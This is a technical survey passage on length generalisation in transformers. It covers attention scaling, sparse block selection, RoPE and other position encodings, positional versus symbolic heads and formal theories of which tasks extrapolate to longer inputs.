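Shi Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved a related result in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*. In their simplified model, all pairs of different tokens have the same similarity $\rho$, each token has similarity 1 with itself, and attention multiplies these values by $\gamma\ln n$. If $\gamma$ is below $1/(1-\rho)$, attention becomes nearly uniform as $n$ grows, and all token vectors end up pointing in the same direction unless the layer also passes its input through unchanged. If $\gamma$ is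 above $1/(1-\rho)$, each token ends up attending only to itself, so attention passes no information between tokens. The lead here is $1-\rho$, so the critical multiplier is again $\ln n$ divided by the lead.

Shi Chen and colleagues argue that this justifies the scaling in YaRN and in the Qwen models, although they list YaRN's multiplier as growing with $(\ln n)^2$. In their model, that growth would eventually make each token attend only to itself. The difference is modest at the lengths people use. For an input eight times the training length, YaRN multiplies attention scores by 1.46.

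*Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) describes $\ln n$ as the scale at which attention concentrates on a limited number of tokens and still depends on content. But *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* proves that the right growth rate depends on how many competitors score close to the top. Let $N(t)$ be the number of tokens within $t$ points of the highest score, including the top token itself. The critical multiplier is then of order

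$$\Lambda=\sup_{t>0}\frac{\ln N(t)}t.$$

If the multiplier grows more slowly than $\Lambda$, the difference in weight between the top two tokens vanishes, and if it grows faster, one token gets all the weight. When all $n-1$ competitors trail by the same $g$ points, $\Lambda=\ln n/g$, as in the calculation above. When the scores are drawn at random from a normal distribution, $\Lambda$ grows as $\sqrt{\ln n}$ instead.

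The best multiplier also varies between trained models. For Qwen-7B-Chat beyond its 8,192-token training length, perplexity was lowest with a multiplier proportional to $(\ln n)^2$ or $(\ln n)^{2.5}$, not Qwen's own $\ln n$. When a model the size of GPT-2 learned a multiplier for each position, the best fit was between $(\ln n)^{0.4}$ and $(\ln n)^{0.5}$. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) let every head of a 120-million-parameter model learn its own scaling in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*. The heads learned very different curves, and a simple logarithm fitted many of them poorly. A single factor for the whole model, like the one Xinying Hu and colleagues used, is therefore a compromise between heads.

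### Ranking the right block

Attention entropy is almost as stable with native sparse attention as with HiLS, but native sparse attention retrieves only 25% of single facts at 32K tokens. Stable entropy shows that attention is still concentrated, but not that it is on the right text.

To choose the right block, a model has to estimate the total attention each block's tokens would receive. If the tokens in a block score $s_j$ for a query, the logarithm of their combined softmax weight, before normalisation, is $\ln\sum_j e^{s_j}$. Averaging the keys gives the average of the scores instead, which can rank blocks wrongly. Suppose one token in a 63-token block scores 10 and the rest score zero. The correct value is 10.0, but the average is 0.16. A block whose 63 tokens all score 0.2 has a correct value of 4.3 but an average of 0.2, so averaging would rank it first.

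HiLS approximates the correct value with

$$\ln\sum_j e^{s_j}\approx\frac{q\cdot k'}{\sqrt d}+b',\qquad k'=\sum_j p_jk_j,\qquad b'=-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j.$$

The weights $p_j$ are the attention that the landmark's own query gives to each token in the block. If the landmark attends mainly to the distinctive token, the summary $k'$ is close to that token's key, and the block gets a score near 10. A small learned adjustment to the query also helps, although Xiang Hu and colleagues do not fully understand why.

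When HiLS was retrained with averaged keys instead of landmark summaries, single-fact retrieval fell from 100% to 92% at 8K and from 99% to 24% at 512K. When it was retrained without the query adjustment, retrieval fell to 99% at 8K and 39% at 512K. So a summary that is nearly good enough at the training length can still fail on much longer inputs.

A model that selected blocks by their exact combined attention weight also did worse on longer inputs, finding 98% of single facts at 32K but only 46% at 128K. Xiang Hu and colleagues suggest that many irrelevant tokens with small weights can together make a block look important, and that learned summaries average out some of this noise.

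Xinying Hu and colleagues then examined the rankings directly. The next table shows how often the block with the planted fact came first or in the top eight in at least one of the rankings that the model's layers and groups of heads produced.

| Model | First, 8K | First, 64K | Top eight, 8K | Top eight, 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiLS, HoPE | 97% | 98% | 97% | 98% |
| HiLS, NoPE | 97% | 74% | 97% | 96% |
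| HiLS, RoPE | 97% | 2% | 97% | 18% |
| Native sparse, HoPE | 29% | 10% | 84% | 34% |
| DashAttention, HoPE | 38% | 1% | 90% | 14% |

Native sparse attention does drop, but it already ranked blocks poorly at 8K. With two groups of heads in each of 16 layers, the model produces 32 rankings. If these were random and independent, the correct block out of 128 would come first in at least one ranking 22% of the time and reach the top eight in at least one 87% of the time. Native sparse attention's figures are 29% and 84%, the first slightly above chance and the second slightly below.

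The model can still answer most questions at 8K because it can select about 2,000 tokens, a quarter of the input. At 64K, the same number of tokens is only 3% of the input, so poor rankings do much more harm. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Hierarchical Sparse Attention Models*, Leng, Hu and colleagues (2025) reach the compatible conclusion that a model needs to select sparingly during training to work well on much longer inputs. By combining sparse selection with better block summaries and a different way of merging the retrieved text, they extended models trained on 4K tokens to 32 million.

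The weakness may also be specific to the version that Xinying Hu and colleagues tested. They describe its compressed values as averages, whereas Yuan and colleagues compress blocks with a small learned network.

Poor ranking does not explain every failure. At 32K, the NoPE version of HiLS ranked the right block first in at least one list for 91% of the single facts and in the top eight for all of them, but answered only 44% correctly. A good ranking in one of the 32 lists may not be enough, or the model may find the right block and then fail to use it.

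### Are the three causes connected?

Xinying Hu and colleagues suggest that position also affects the other two causes. Across the HoPE, T5 and NoPE versions of HiLS, the easier it was to read position from the model's internal state, the more entropy changed and the less often the right block came first at 64K.

This comparison has only three points, so two unrelated measures would still line up in the expected order one time in six. The encodings also differ in more than how readable they make position. HoPE rotates most pairs, T5 biases change the scores of individual tokens, and NoPE does neither. Changing the readability of position within one trained model would be a more direct test.

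### Larger models and other tasks

Xiang Hu and colleagues converted 5% of the training texts into retrieval tasks like those in the test, because models this small are poor at following instructions. The scores therefore show whether a model can apply a skill it has practised to longer inputs, but not whether it would develop that skill from ordinary text. The researchers still consider small models the better test of block selection, since larger ones may compensate for inaccurate retrieval.

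Their experiment with a larger model supports the findings on position encoding. They replaced the full-attention layers of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, with HiLS and trained the modified model on another 50 billion tokens at a context length of 8K. For comparison, they gave a full-attention version the same further training. The table shows average scores on RULER.

| Model | 8K | 16K | 64K | 128K |
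|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiLS, HoPE | 99.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 94.7 |
| HiLS, NoPE | 99.7 | 73.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| HiLS, RoPE | 98.7 | 50.7 | 4.3 | 1.0 |
| Full attention, RoPE | 99.7 | 33.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

The comparison between architectures may depend on model size. Huang and colleagues adapted 8-billion-parameter models to 16K-token inputs and tested them at that length. DashAttention averaged 83.6 on RULER, close to full attention's 85.3, while native sparse attention scored 55.0. The 345-million-parameter DashAttention model's weak results at 8K may therefore reflect its small size or its training. Huang and colleagues did not test beyond the training length, so their results do not show whether a larger DashAttention model would extrapolate better.

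On LongBench, which uses more realistic tasks, the differences between encodings mostly disappear. The 7-billion-parameter HiLS models scored 33.2 with both HoPE and NoPE, and 30.0 with RoPE. Probably few LongBench texts are long enough to cause the failure that brings NoPE's score close to zero on RULER at 64K.

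## Counting back compared with matching symbols

The RULER tasks identify their targets by content, such as a key or a variable name. Other tasks identify a target by its position, such as fifth from the end. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained the same small transformer on one task of each kind. Matching still worked on inputs about 50 times longer than those in training, while counting barely worked beyond the training length.

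### The number task and the letter task

The model has 12 layers with one attention head each and uses RoPE. Every training input has 17 tokens, and the model needs one to four jumps to reach the answer.

In the number task, letters come before numbers. The model starts at the last number, moves back that many places, and repeats this until it lands on a letter. In the shorter example "p q r s 4 1 3 2", the final 2 leads to the 1, the 1 leads to the 4, and the 4 leads to p, which is the answer.

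In the letter task, each token is a pair of characters. The model starts at the last pair and finds the earlier pair that begins with its second letter. It repeats this step until it reaches a pair with a number in it. In "a4 b3 c2 d1 gb hc eg fe", fe leads to eg, eg to gb, and gb to the answer, b3. Rearranging the earlier pairs would not change the answer.

### Positional and symbolic heads

To see how the model solved each task, the researchers classified its attention heads with a method from Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*. The method swaps two blocks of tokens in a head's input and checks where the attention goes. A positional head keeps attending to the same positions, whichever tokens are there, while a symbolic head's attention follows the tokens to their new positions.

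Let $a$ and $b$ be the attention weights on the two blocks before the swap, and let $v'$ hold the weights at the same two places afterwards. The scores for this swap are

$$s_{\text{pos}}=\cos\big(v',(a,b)\big),\qquad s_{\text{sym}}=\cos\big(v',(b,a)\big),$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The head's final scores are averages over many swaps, in which swaps between blocks with very different weights count more.

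For attention weights of 0.8 and 0.1, a purely positional head gets a positional score of 1 and a symbolic score of 0.25, and a purely symbolic head gets the reverse. A head that attends evenly to everything gets 1 on both, because no swap changes its attention. The 2025 paper proves that only such a head can be fully positional and fully symbolic at once.

The swaps apply to the vectors that enter the head, not to the original words. A head in a late layer can therefore count as symbolic even if it matches position information that earlier layers wrote into those vectors. Every NoPE head counts as symbolic by this definition, although NoPE models track position.

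When Gemma 2 2B had to recall one of 256 pairs of names and colours, attention heads in early layers were mostly positional and those in late layers were more symbolic. The positional behaviour came mainly from fairly fast rotary pairs, and the symbolic behaviour from slow ones.

Experiments on a one-layer model with a single rotary pair give causal evidence for this link, because the researchers controlled the rotation speed. The model could learn to output the token at a stated index only if the pair rotated fast enough, and could learn to look up a symbol only if it rotated slowly enough. Accuracy was lowest for answers in the middle of the input when the pair was too slow for the index task, but highest there when it was too fast for the lookup task.

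### What training produced

At the start of training, the 12-layer model's heads attended almost evenly and scored high on both measures. Accuracy on each task reached its maximum when the heads had become pure, scoring high on one measure and low on the other. Training on the letter task produced only symbolic heads. Training on the number task produced positional heads, which did the counting, and symbolic heads, which carried the answer through the remaining layers to the output.

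Urrutia and colleagues conclude that the number task requires both kinds of head. Their analysis supports a weaker claim, since they note that a positional head could also carry the answer forward. The link between purity and accuracy is also a correlation, based on one training run per task.

The attention patterns suggest how the model combines jumps. In the number task, the model copies a token to the position of the number that points to it, but only if that token is a letter. In the example above, it first copies p to the position of the 4, then from there to the 1, and then to the final 2. Longer chains need more counting heads, and the model learned one-jump problems first, then two, three and four. In the letter task, each layer can replace a pair with the pair it points to. The model learned all four chain lengths at nearly the same time, once the last symbolic head had formed.

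### The gap between the best and second-best token

Urrutia and colleagues show that one head with one rotary pair can perform either operation. Let $\theta$ be the angle the pair turns per token.

For counting, all keys are the same vector, like the carrier in Singh's copying head, but the query's initial rotation depends on the number $m$. A token at distance $\Delta$ then gets the score $\cos(\theta(\Delta-m))$. In the trained model's second layer, the keys did point in roughly one direction, and the queries' directions varied with $m$.

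For matching, the $N$ letters have directions evenly spaced around a circle, $\omega=2\pi/N$ apart. Each key points in the direction of its pair's first letter, and the query points in the direction of the letter it is looking for. If the two letters are $r$ steps apart on the circle, the score is $\cos(r\omega+\theta\Delta)$. Rotation only interferes with matching, so $\theta$ should be small or zero.

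The researchers call the difference between the highest and second-highest scores the discrepancy. When it reaches zero, the head can no longer tell the right token from a wrong one. For an input of $n$ tokens, the discrepancies of the two constructions satisfy

$$G_{\text{count}}(n)\le\min\!\Big(1-\cos\theta,\;\frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}\Big),\qquad G_{\text{match}}(n)\le1-\cos(\omega-n\theta).$$

Counting is limited by the target's neighbour, which is only one step of rotation away, and also by tokens farther off. The angles after 0 to $n$ steps are $n+1$ points on a circle. If the circle is cut into $n$ equal arcs, two of the points must share an arc, so some number of steps from 1 to $n$ brings the pair back to within $2\pi/n$ of where it started. A token that many places from the target scores almost as high as the target.

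With eight letters and no rotation, the limit for matching is 0.29 at every length. At 0.0027 radians per token, the average rotation speed in one layer of the trained letter model, the limit for matching falls from 0.26 at 17 tokens to 0.13 at 100. The limit for counting falls from 0.07 to 0.002 over the same range, whatever the rotation speed.

### How far each task extended

The researchers lengthened the test inputs by adding tokens at the beginning, which left the original problem at the end. The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy up to 850 tokens, while the number model hardly generalised.

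The target was therefore never farther away than in training. The result shows that matching still works with many more distractors at new distances, but not that it can retrieve a target from a new distance. The letter task may also have been easier than its length suggests. Eight letters and eight numbers make only 64 pairs, so the added text must repeat them many times. Any copies of the correct pair would support the right answer instead of distracting from it.

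The early layers of the number model had an average rotation speed of about 0.87 radians per token. At that speed, a pair completes almost exactly four turns in 29 tokens. A head that used only this pair could barely distinguish its target from a token 29 places beyond it, and no training input was long enough to contain such a token.

A real head can combine pairs with different speeds, which rarely return to their starting angles together. If $k$ pairs contribute equally, the same argument gives a limit on the discrepancy of about $2\pi^2/n^{2/k}$, which shrinks much more slowly. This may be how Singh's head kept copying from a fixed distance at three times its training length. The letter model also outperformed its one-pair construction, for which the limit reaches zero at 291 tokens. The formulas therefore predict which task extends further, but not where either trained model fails.

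Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, tested targets at new distances in inputs of the usual length, a case that Urrutia's design leaves out. Their eight-layer models read 256 tokens at a time. At a second marker, the model had to reproduce the ten tokens that came before the first. In training, the markers were 15 to 25 tokens apart. All models did well in that range. Outside it, accuracy fell most with RoPE, less with ALiBi and least with NoPE. One possible reason is that RoPE makes it easy to learn the trained distances themselves, while a NoPE model has to rely more on finding the first marker by its content.

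### Counting and matching in large models

Urrutia and colleagues also gave one-jump versions of both tasks to three commercial models, with reasoning switched off. The prompt explained the rule and gave examples. Each cell shows percent accuracy on the number task, then on the letter task.

| Items in the list | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 87 / 98 | 56 / 95 | 34 / 89 |
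| 32 | 45 / 99 | 23 / 96 | 15 / 88 |
| 100 | 8 / 85 | 7 / 66 | 6 / 86 |
| 300 | 6 / 40 | 4 / 50 | 5 / 80 |

All three models were far more accurate at matching symbols than at counting back. But a list of 300 short items takes up only a small fraction of the input these models accept, so unfamiliar positions cannot explain the errors. Longer lists also allowed larger counts, whereas in the small model the distance to the target stayed the same. An item such as "k7" may take up more than one token, so counting back ten items may mean looking back more than ten tokens.

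The selection of models also favoured the letter task, because Urrutia and colleagues included only models that scored at least 85% on it with 16 items and set no such requirement for the number task. The table is good evidence that counting in one step is hard for large models, but it provides little evidence about which heads they use.

### Addition with digit-place labels

Adding long numbers seems to require counting, because the model has to find the digits in the same column, and the distance between them depends on how long the numbers are. In 653 + 049, the two hundreds digits are four tokens apart. In a sum of two 30-digit numbers, the leading digits are 31 tokens apart.

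An early remedy was to write a label in front of every digit, as in "a6b5c3 + a0b4c9", so the model could match labels. These index hints doubled the input length, and results were erratic. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) reports that some training runs were near perfect on 100-digit sums while others scored 0% at 90 digits. *Position as Probability* (2025) lists 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums after training on 40 digits with one relative encoding, and 0% with RoPE.

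Two groups then moved the labels into the position encoding. McLeish and colleagues' version, Abacus embeddings, gives each digit a learned vector for its place in its number. Numbers are written units digit first, so digits in the same column share a vector. As with randomised positions, the labels start at a random value during training. For Abacus, this value is from 1 to 100.

Models trained on numbers of up to 20 digits reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums and could handle 120 digits. The largest label that training can produce is also about 120, so the range of labels limits the method. On sums of numbers longer than those in training, up to 100 digits, a standard transformer averaged 92.9% accuracy. A model that applied the same layers repeatedly and received the input again each time averaged 99.1%.

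Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, developed a similar method independently. They pad the shorter number with zeros and write the answer backwards, and the labels tie each answer digit to its column as well. With a starting label of 11, the sum 653 + 49 = 702 becomes:

| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
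| Label | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 |

To produce the 7, the model has to add the two digits labelled 11, which are 6 and 0, and work out whether there is a carry. The digits labelled 12 are 5 and 4, which add to 9, but the answer digit with that label is 0. That column must have come to 10, so there is a carry of 1.

Cho and colleagues found this division of work in a one-layer model with two heads, trained on sums of up to five digits. On six-digit sums, one head attended to the two digits to be added and the other to the three tokens that determine the carry. They also proved that a model with this architecture can add numbers whose length grows exponentially with the size of its vectors.

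Models trained on up to 10, 20 and 30 digits exceeded 95% accuracy on sums of up to 70, 135 and 200 digits respectively, and 200 was the most the labels allowed. Giving related digits the same label made the difference. Ordinary absolute positions with a random starting index did not generalise well, even though they also train every position vector.

Later work relaxed some of the restrictions. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024), a follow-up by the same group, gives each digit one label for its place and another for the number it belongs to, and has the model write out intermediate sums. This let models add more numbers, and longer ones, than in training. In *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025), the model learns to predict each new token's label itself, for a task in which the right labels vary from one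 input to the next.

These methods still depend on someone knowing which tokens belong together. Cho and colleagues leave open how to find such labels for ordinary language, where the structure is implicit.

### Which tasks should generalise

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) proposed the RASP-L conjecture, that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs on a task if a short RASP-L program solves it at every length. RASP-L is a small programming language whose operations resemble what a transformer's layers can easily learn.

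According to *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), such programs exist for counting, sorting and copying a string in which no token repeats. None is known for addition, for parity (whether a string contains an even number of ones), or for copying a string with repeated tokens. The two copying tasks differ in the same way as Urrutia's. The model can find its place by matching the last token it copied, but only if no token repeats, because a repeated token matches in more than one place.

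The conjecture is about what training finds, and the existence of a program does not guarantee that training will find it. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) objects that a large, randomly initialised transformer mixes many computations and may not easily learn a short program.

Xinting Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a theorem in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. They use C-RASP, a related language in which information passes between tokens only by counting how many earlier positions meet some condition, and extend it with position operations. By their theorem, if a program in the extended language solves a task, transformers with learned absolute positions generalise to longer inputs on that task. The proof assumes an idealised learner, though. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome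 Them)* (2026) explains that the proof considers a sequence of transformers trained on ever longer inputs and shows that they settle on the same algorithm, but does not show that one model trained by gradient descent up to a given length will do so.

The framework also predicts failures. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) names two tasks that C-RASP programs cannot solve even with position operations: parity, and finding the most recent non-filler symbol. In experiments, transformers generalise poorly on both. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) adds that the framework can express retrieval by a unique key, but not retrieval from the last occurrence of a repeated key.

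For that last task, the model must find the right key and then choose its latest copy, so it needs both symbol matching and position. The 2025 paper by Urrutia and colleagues proves that no simple head that is purely positional or purely symbolic can do it. One head with two rotary pairs can do it for any fixed input length, if one pair doesn't rotate and the other rotates slowly enough. The construction depends on the length, so it does not contradict the C-RASP result.

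Han and colleagues ask more narrowly whether a single head that uses only positions still attends to the right place in longer inputs. They fit the head's scores at the training length, apply them to a longer input, and measure the share of new positions where the highest score is still in the right place. In their one-head experiments, this share separated the combinations of task and encoding that generalised from those that did not, but it predicted this no better than the familiar rule of thumb that relative encodings suit fixed distances and absolute encodings suit fixed places. A task that a head could solve by content generalised even where the calculated share was zero.

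C-RASP has the opposite limitation, because it cannot represent attention that depends on a match between query and key. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared the predictions of C-RASP and six other theories with the results of trained models. C-RASP predicts that a task with repeated lookups, similar to the letter task, is hard, yet small transformers learned it and generalised to longer inputs. None of the seven theories matched all the results. Predictions of failure were right more often than predictions of success, though sometimes for the wrong reason. On parity, for example, the models could not fit their training data, which suggests that training was the obstacle.

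### What rotation can express

Huang's theorem covers models with absolute positions or none. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*, extend the formal analysis to rotary models that compute with limited numerical precision. They consider a head that looks back $k$ places using the score $C\cos(\theta(\Delta-k))$. Over $L$ tokens, the target's lead is at least

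$$C\Big(1-\max_{1\le t\le L}\cos(\theta t)\Big),$$

which is Urrutia's discrepancy for counting, multiplied by a scale $C$. If the lead is large enough, rounding turns the weights of all other tokens into exact zeros and the head selects its target perfectly. For any chosen length, some rotation speed, scale and precision achieve this. Once those are fixed, the lead keeps shrinking as the input grows, so the guarantee ends at some length.

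The result is different if every rotary pair repeats exactly after a whole number of tokens, as in Resonance RoPE. Such a model can recognise patterns that depend on a position's remainder after division, such as whether a string has even length. Among models trained on strings of up to 40 tokens, the best one with suitable periods was perfect on strings of up to 500 tokens, the longest tested. Conventional RoPE did not generalise perfectly with any base tried.

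On other tasks, rotation helped with nearby tokens and interfered with distant ones. When the model had to check whether a string ended in a certain letter, RoPE stayed perfect on longer strings than NoPE did with six of seven bases. When it had to check the first letter, NoPE stayed perfect up to 470 tokens on average, while RoPE's limit ranged from 147 to 403 depending on the base. Jerad and colleagues conjecture that leaving some coordinates unrotated would improve access to distant tokens and keep the advantage on nearby ones, but the RoPE models in these tests rotated every coordinate.

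## Whether rotary attention can tell tokens and positions apart in long windows

In Urrutia's formulas, the right token's lead over its competitors shrinks as the input grows, whether or not the distances occurred in training. RoPE might therefore limit a model even within its training length. Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) argue that it does in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably*. They prove that as the context grows, the probability that a rotary head favours a much farther token over a nearer one approaches one half, which is no better than guessing. The probability that a key outscores another at one position but loses to it at a different position also approaches one half.

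### Where the one half comes from

When a query and key are fixed and only the distance between them varies, each rotary pair contributes $a_f$ times the cosine of an angle that changes linearly with distance. The pair's strength $a_f$ is the product of the lengths of the query's and key's two-dimensional vectors in that pair, divided by $\sqrt d$. If a pair completes many turns within the window, its angle takes all values about equally often, so its cosine averages about zero and its squared cosine about one half. If no pair is much stronger than the rest and their angles are roughly independent, the scores across all distances approximately follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\frac12\sum_f a_f^2$.

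Near and far stretches of the window then have the same distribution of scores, so the farther token scores higher half of the time. For two keys at the same distance, the difference between their scores is again a sum of rotating arrows. Rotating every arrow by half a turn flips the sign of that sum. If all combinations of angles are equally likely, each key therefore scores higher at half of the distances.

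Du and colleagues also prove that a score can stay the same when a key moves or when a different token replaces it. Rounding makes such ties more common. There are only 128 bfloat16 numbers from 8 up to 16, so thousands of scores in that range must include many ties. *When Precision Meets Position* reports that bfloat16 also makes RoPE deviate from a purely relative encoding, and that the error builds up as the context grows. A tie does harm only if it involves the token the head should attend to, and computing scores at higher precision can avoid many ties.

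The one-half result requires the pairs a head relies on to complete many turns, which takes very long inputs. With Llama 3's base of 500,000, 15 of the 64 pairs do not complete a turn even within 131,072 tokens. A head that relies on those pairs can keep a failure rate far below one half. Du and colleagues conclude from tests that multiple heads and layers are not enough to overcome the limitations. But Llama 3.1 8B scored 77% on RULER at 128K tokens in An's experiments, which would be impossible if its heads ranked keys at random. Current models approach the theorem's limit to different degrees.

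### Choosing the base

Raising the base makes the pairs rotate more slowly. According to Du and colleagues, this helps an attention head distinguish different tokens but makes positions harder to distinguish, and no base preserves both abilities.

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length*, had already calculated how large the base must be for the first of these abilities. They compared a key similar to the query (the query plus random noise) with an unrelated key. If all coordinates vary independently and by the same amount, the similar key's average lead at distance $\Delta$ is proportional to

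$$B(\Delta)=\sum_{f}\cos(\omega_f\Delta).$$

With 64 pairs, this sum is 64 at distance zero and tends to fall as distance grows. Where it is negative, unrelated keys score higher on average than similar ones. The table shows the smallest base that keeps the sum nonnegative throughout the window, along with the bases of three models trained at those lengths.

| Window | Minimum base | Model and its base |
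|---|---|---|
| 4K | 27,000 | Llama 2 7B: 10,000 |
| 8K | 84,000 | Llama 3 8B: 500,000 |
| 32K | 640,000 | Mistral 7B v0.2: 1,000,000 |
| 128K | 7.8 million | – |
| 1M | 510 million | – |

Llama 2's rotary base is below the minimum for its own training length. Men and colleagues note that the bound is not strict, because stacked layers can relay information over greater distances than one layer covers. The bound also assumes equal variation across pairs. In a head with most of its strength in slow pairs, the similar key continues to score higher over longer distances.

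Their experiments show that keeping rotation angles within the range seen in training is not enough for a model to retrieve information. They trained Llama 2 7B further on 32K-token texts with a base of 500, so that even the slowest pair of dimensions completed a turn every 2,850 tokens. Perplexity stayed low up to 128K tokens, but the model could not retrieve information from inputs as short as 1K tokens. When they varied the base, perplexity hardly changed, but accuracy at finding one record among many similar ones fell sharply when the base was below the calculated minimum. A base of 200,000 gave the best perplexity but very low retrieval accuracy.

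Men and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch on 4,096-token texts with a base of 100, to test whether these failures came only from changing the base of a finished model. The new model could retrieve information only from about the latest 500 tokens. This is good evidence that RoPE can limit a model within its training length, though developers would not choose a base that small.

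They also extended Llama 2 to 32K tokens using two methods that avoid unfamiliar angles. The first used a base of 5 million, which keeps $B(\Delta)$ positive. The second rescaled fast and slow pairs differently and made $B(\Delta)$ negative at 2,554 distances. At 30K tokens, the first model retrieved 27% of the records and the second retrieved none.

*Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (Feilong Liu, 2026) derives further lower bounds on the base by treating rotary pairs as oscillators. Such bounds assume that every pair rotates. But in RoPE-ID, half of the pairs don't rotate, and each of these adds a constant 1 to Men's sum. The other half can subtract at most the same total, so the sum can't be negative at any length.

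### Unequal strengths

Yuyang Wu and two colleagues refined the theory in September 2026. Two of the three had also worked on Du's paper. That paper's normal approximation requires that no pair dominates, and its estimates for particular lengths require further regularity in the strengths. The newer analysis allows any strengths, so it can use queries and keys recorded from trained models.

It concentrates on two failures. One is semantic reversal, in which position alone reverses a head's preference between two tokens. For example, when the query comes from the word "country", the key for "France" scores higher than the key for "chair" if both are compared right next to the query. The preference has reversed if "chair" scores higher when both keys are moved to the same greater distance. $D(\Delta)$ is the score of "France" minus the score of "chair" at distance $\Delta$, and the reversal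 rate in a window of $M$ tokens is the share of distances at which $D(\Delta)<0$.

Positional insensitivity means that moving a key by one token barely changes its score. The measure is

$$g(\Delta)=\frac{|s(\Delta+1)-s(\Delta)|}{U},\qquad U=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_f a_f^2},$$

and the head is insensitive at that distance if $g$ is below a chosen threshold. Dividing by the overall strength $U$ makes heads with large and small scores comparable.

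Both failures depend on the high-frequency share $r_H$, which is the strength of the fast pairs, $U_H$, divided by $U$. Fast pairs make neighbouring positions distinguishable, but they also add fluctuations that can reverse a preference. To see the size of the effect, suppose one pair that hardly turns favours the right key, and equally strong fast pairs make up the rest. For the difference between the two keys' scores, the reversal rate is then about

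$$\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt2\,\frac{\sqrt{1-r_H^2}}{r_H}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. The table uses Llama 3's frequencies and 32,768 tokens, where 42 pairs complete at least one turn.

| High-frequency share | Reversal rate | Typical change per token, relative to U |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | under 0.01% | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 7% | 0.13 |
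| 0.9 | 25% | 0.17 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 0.18 |

A head with a share of 0.5 keeps half of the maximum sensitivity and almost never reverses, so the trade-off need not be severe.

Strengths in real heads can be far less even than in Du's analysis. In the first layer of Qwen3-8B, one pair accounted for 92% of the squared strength in a large sample of score differences. That pair turns by only 0.54 radians over 32,768 tokens, so the one-half result has little bearing on these comparisons at that length. Han and Ji also found dominant slow pairs in Llama.

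### A bound on one comparison

Wu and colleagues also prove a limit on context length. They fix one query and two keys in one head, then set a maximum acceptable reversal rate and a minimum acceptable change per token. As the window grows, more dimension pairs count as fast, and the remaining slow pairs turn too little per token to provide the required change. The fast pairs must then hold a minimum share of the strength, which implies a minimum reversal rate. Beyond some length, the comparison cannot meet both requirements.

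The theorem applies only to windows where the score difference is close enough to normally distributed. Longer windows do not make the distribution exactly normal, because a score made of finitely many pairs cannot exceed the sum of their strengths, while a normal variable has no maximum.

The proven limit also lies far beyond practical lengths. With the constants used to check the theory on Qwen3-8B, a pair counts as fast only if it completes about 1,030 turns in the window, and only 8 of the 64 pairs do so at 32,768 tokens. If the required change per token is no more than about 1.3 times $U$, the bound rules out nothing until all 64 pairs count as fast, which takes about 5 billion tokens by the frequency formula. For their measurements, Wu and colleagues use a looser threshold of about one turn, which they chose by observation.

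Even a tight bound would not apply to a whole model, because one head can tell tokens apart while another tells positions apart. For example, one can use slow pairs to find "France" while the other uses fast pairs to find the word before it. Barbero's analysis of Gemma and Urrutia's number task both showed heads specialising in this way. The theorem also compares two keys at the same distance, which never happens in a real text. Finally, later layers can correct one head's mistake.

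Partial rotation changes the result for tokens but not for positions. The unrotated coordinates add a term to each key's score that depends on the key but not on its distance. If this term favours the right key, it can prevent the wrong key from scoring higher at any distance. When a head compares the same key at two positions, the term cancels out, so it doesn't help distinguish which position is nearer.

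### Rotary dimensions left unused

In *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, Chiang and Yogatama (2025) suspected that heads cannot use fast pairs to retrieve distant information. The distance to the target varies between inputs, so a fast pair may raise the target's attention score in one input and lower it in another.

In the first experiment, a single attention head was trained to retrieve values by their keys. With RoPE, the head learned small weights for the fast-rotating dimensions, and removing those dimensions hardly affected the loss. Without RoPE, the dimensions showed no such difference.

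They then gave three language models questions with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They set some of the 64 rotary pairs to zero in the heads that attended most to the documents. The table shows average accuracy when the answer was in the first, tenth or last document.

| Pairs removed | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 56.7 | 58.7 |
| 8 fastest | 55.0 | 56.9 | 61.3 |
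| 16 fastest | 53.4 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| 8 slowest | 27.7 | 46.2 | 19.9 |
| 16 slowest | 15.2 | 36.6 | 0.6 |

The retrieval heads therefore did not need a quarter of their pairs. Chiang and Yogatama also conclude that the slow pairs matter more at greater distances. In Llama, removing the eight slowest pairs lowered accuracy from 60% to 14% for answers in the first document but slightly raised it for answers in the last document, which is closest to the question. OLMo showed a weaker version of this pattern, but in Qwen accuracy fell to about 20% wherever the answer was.

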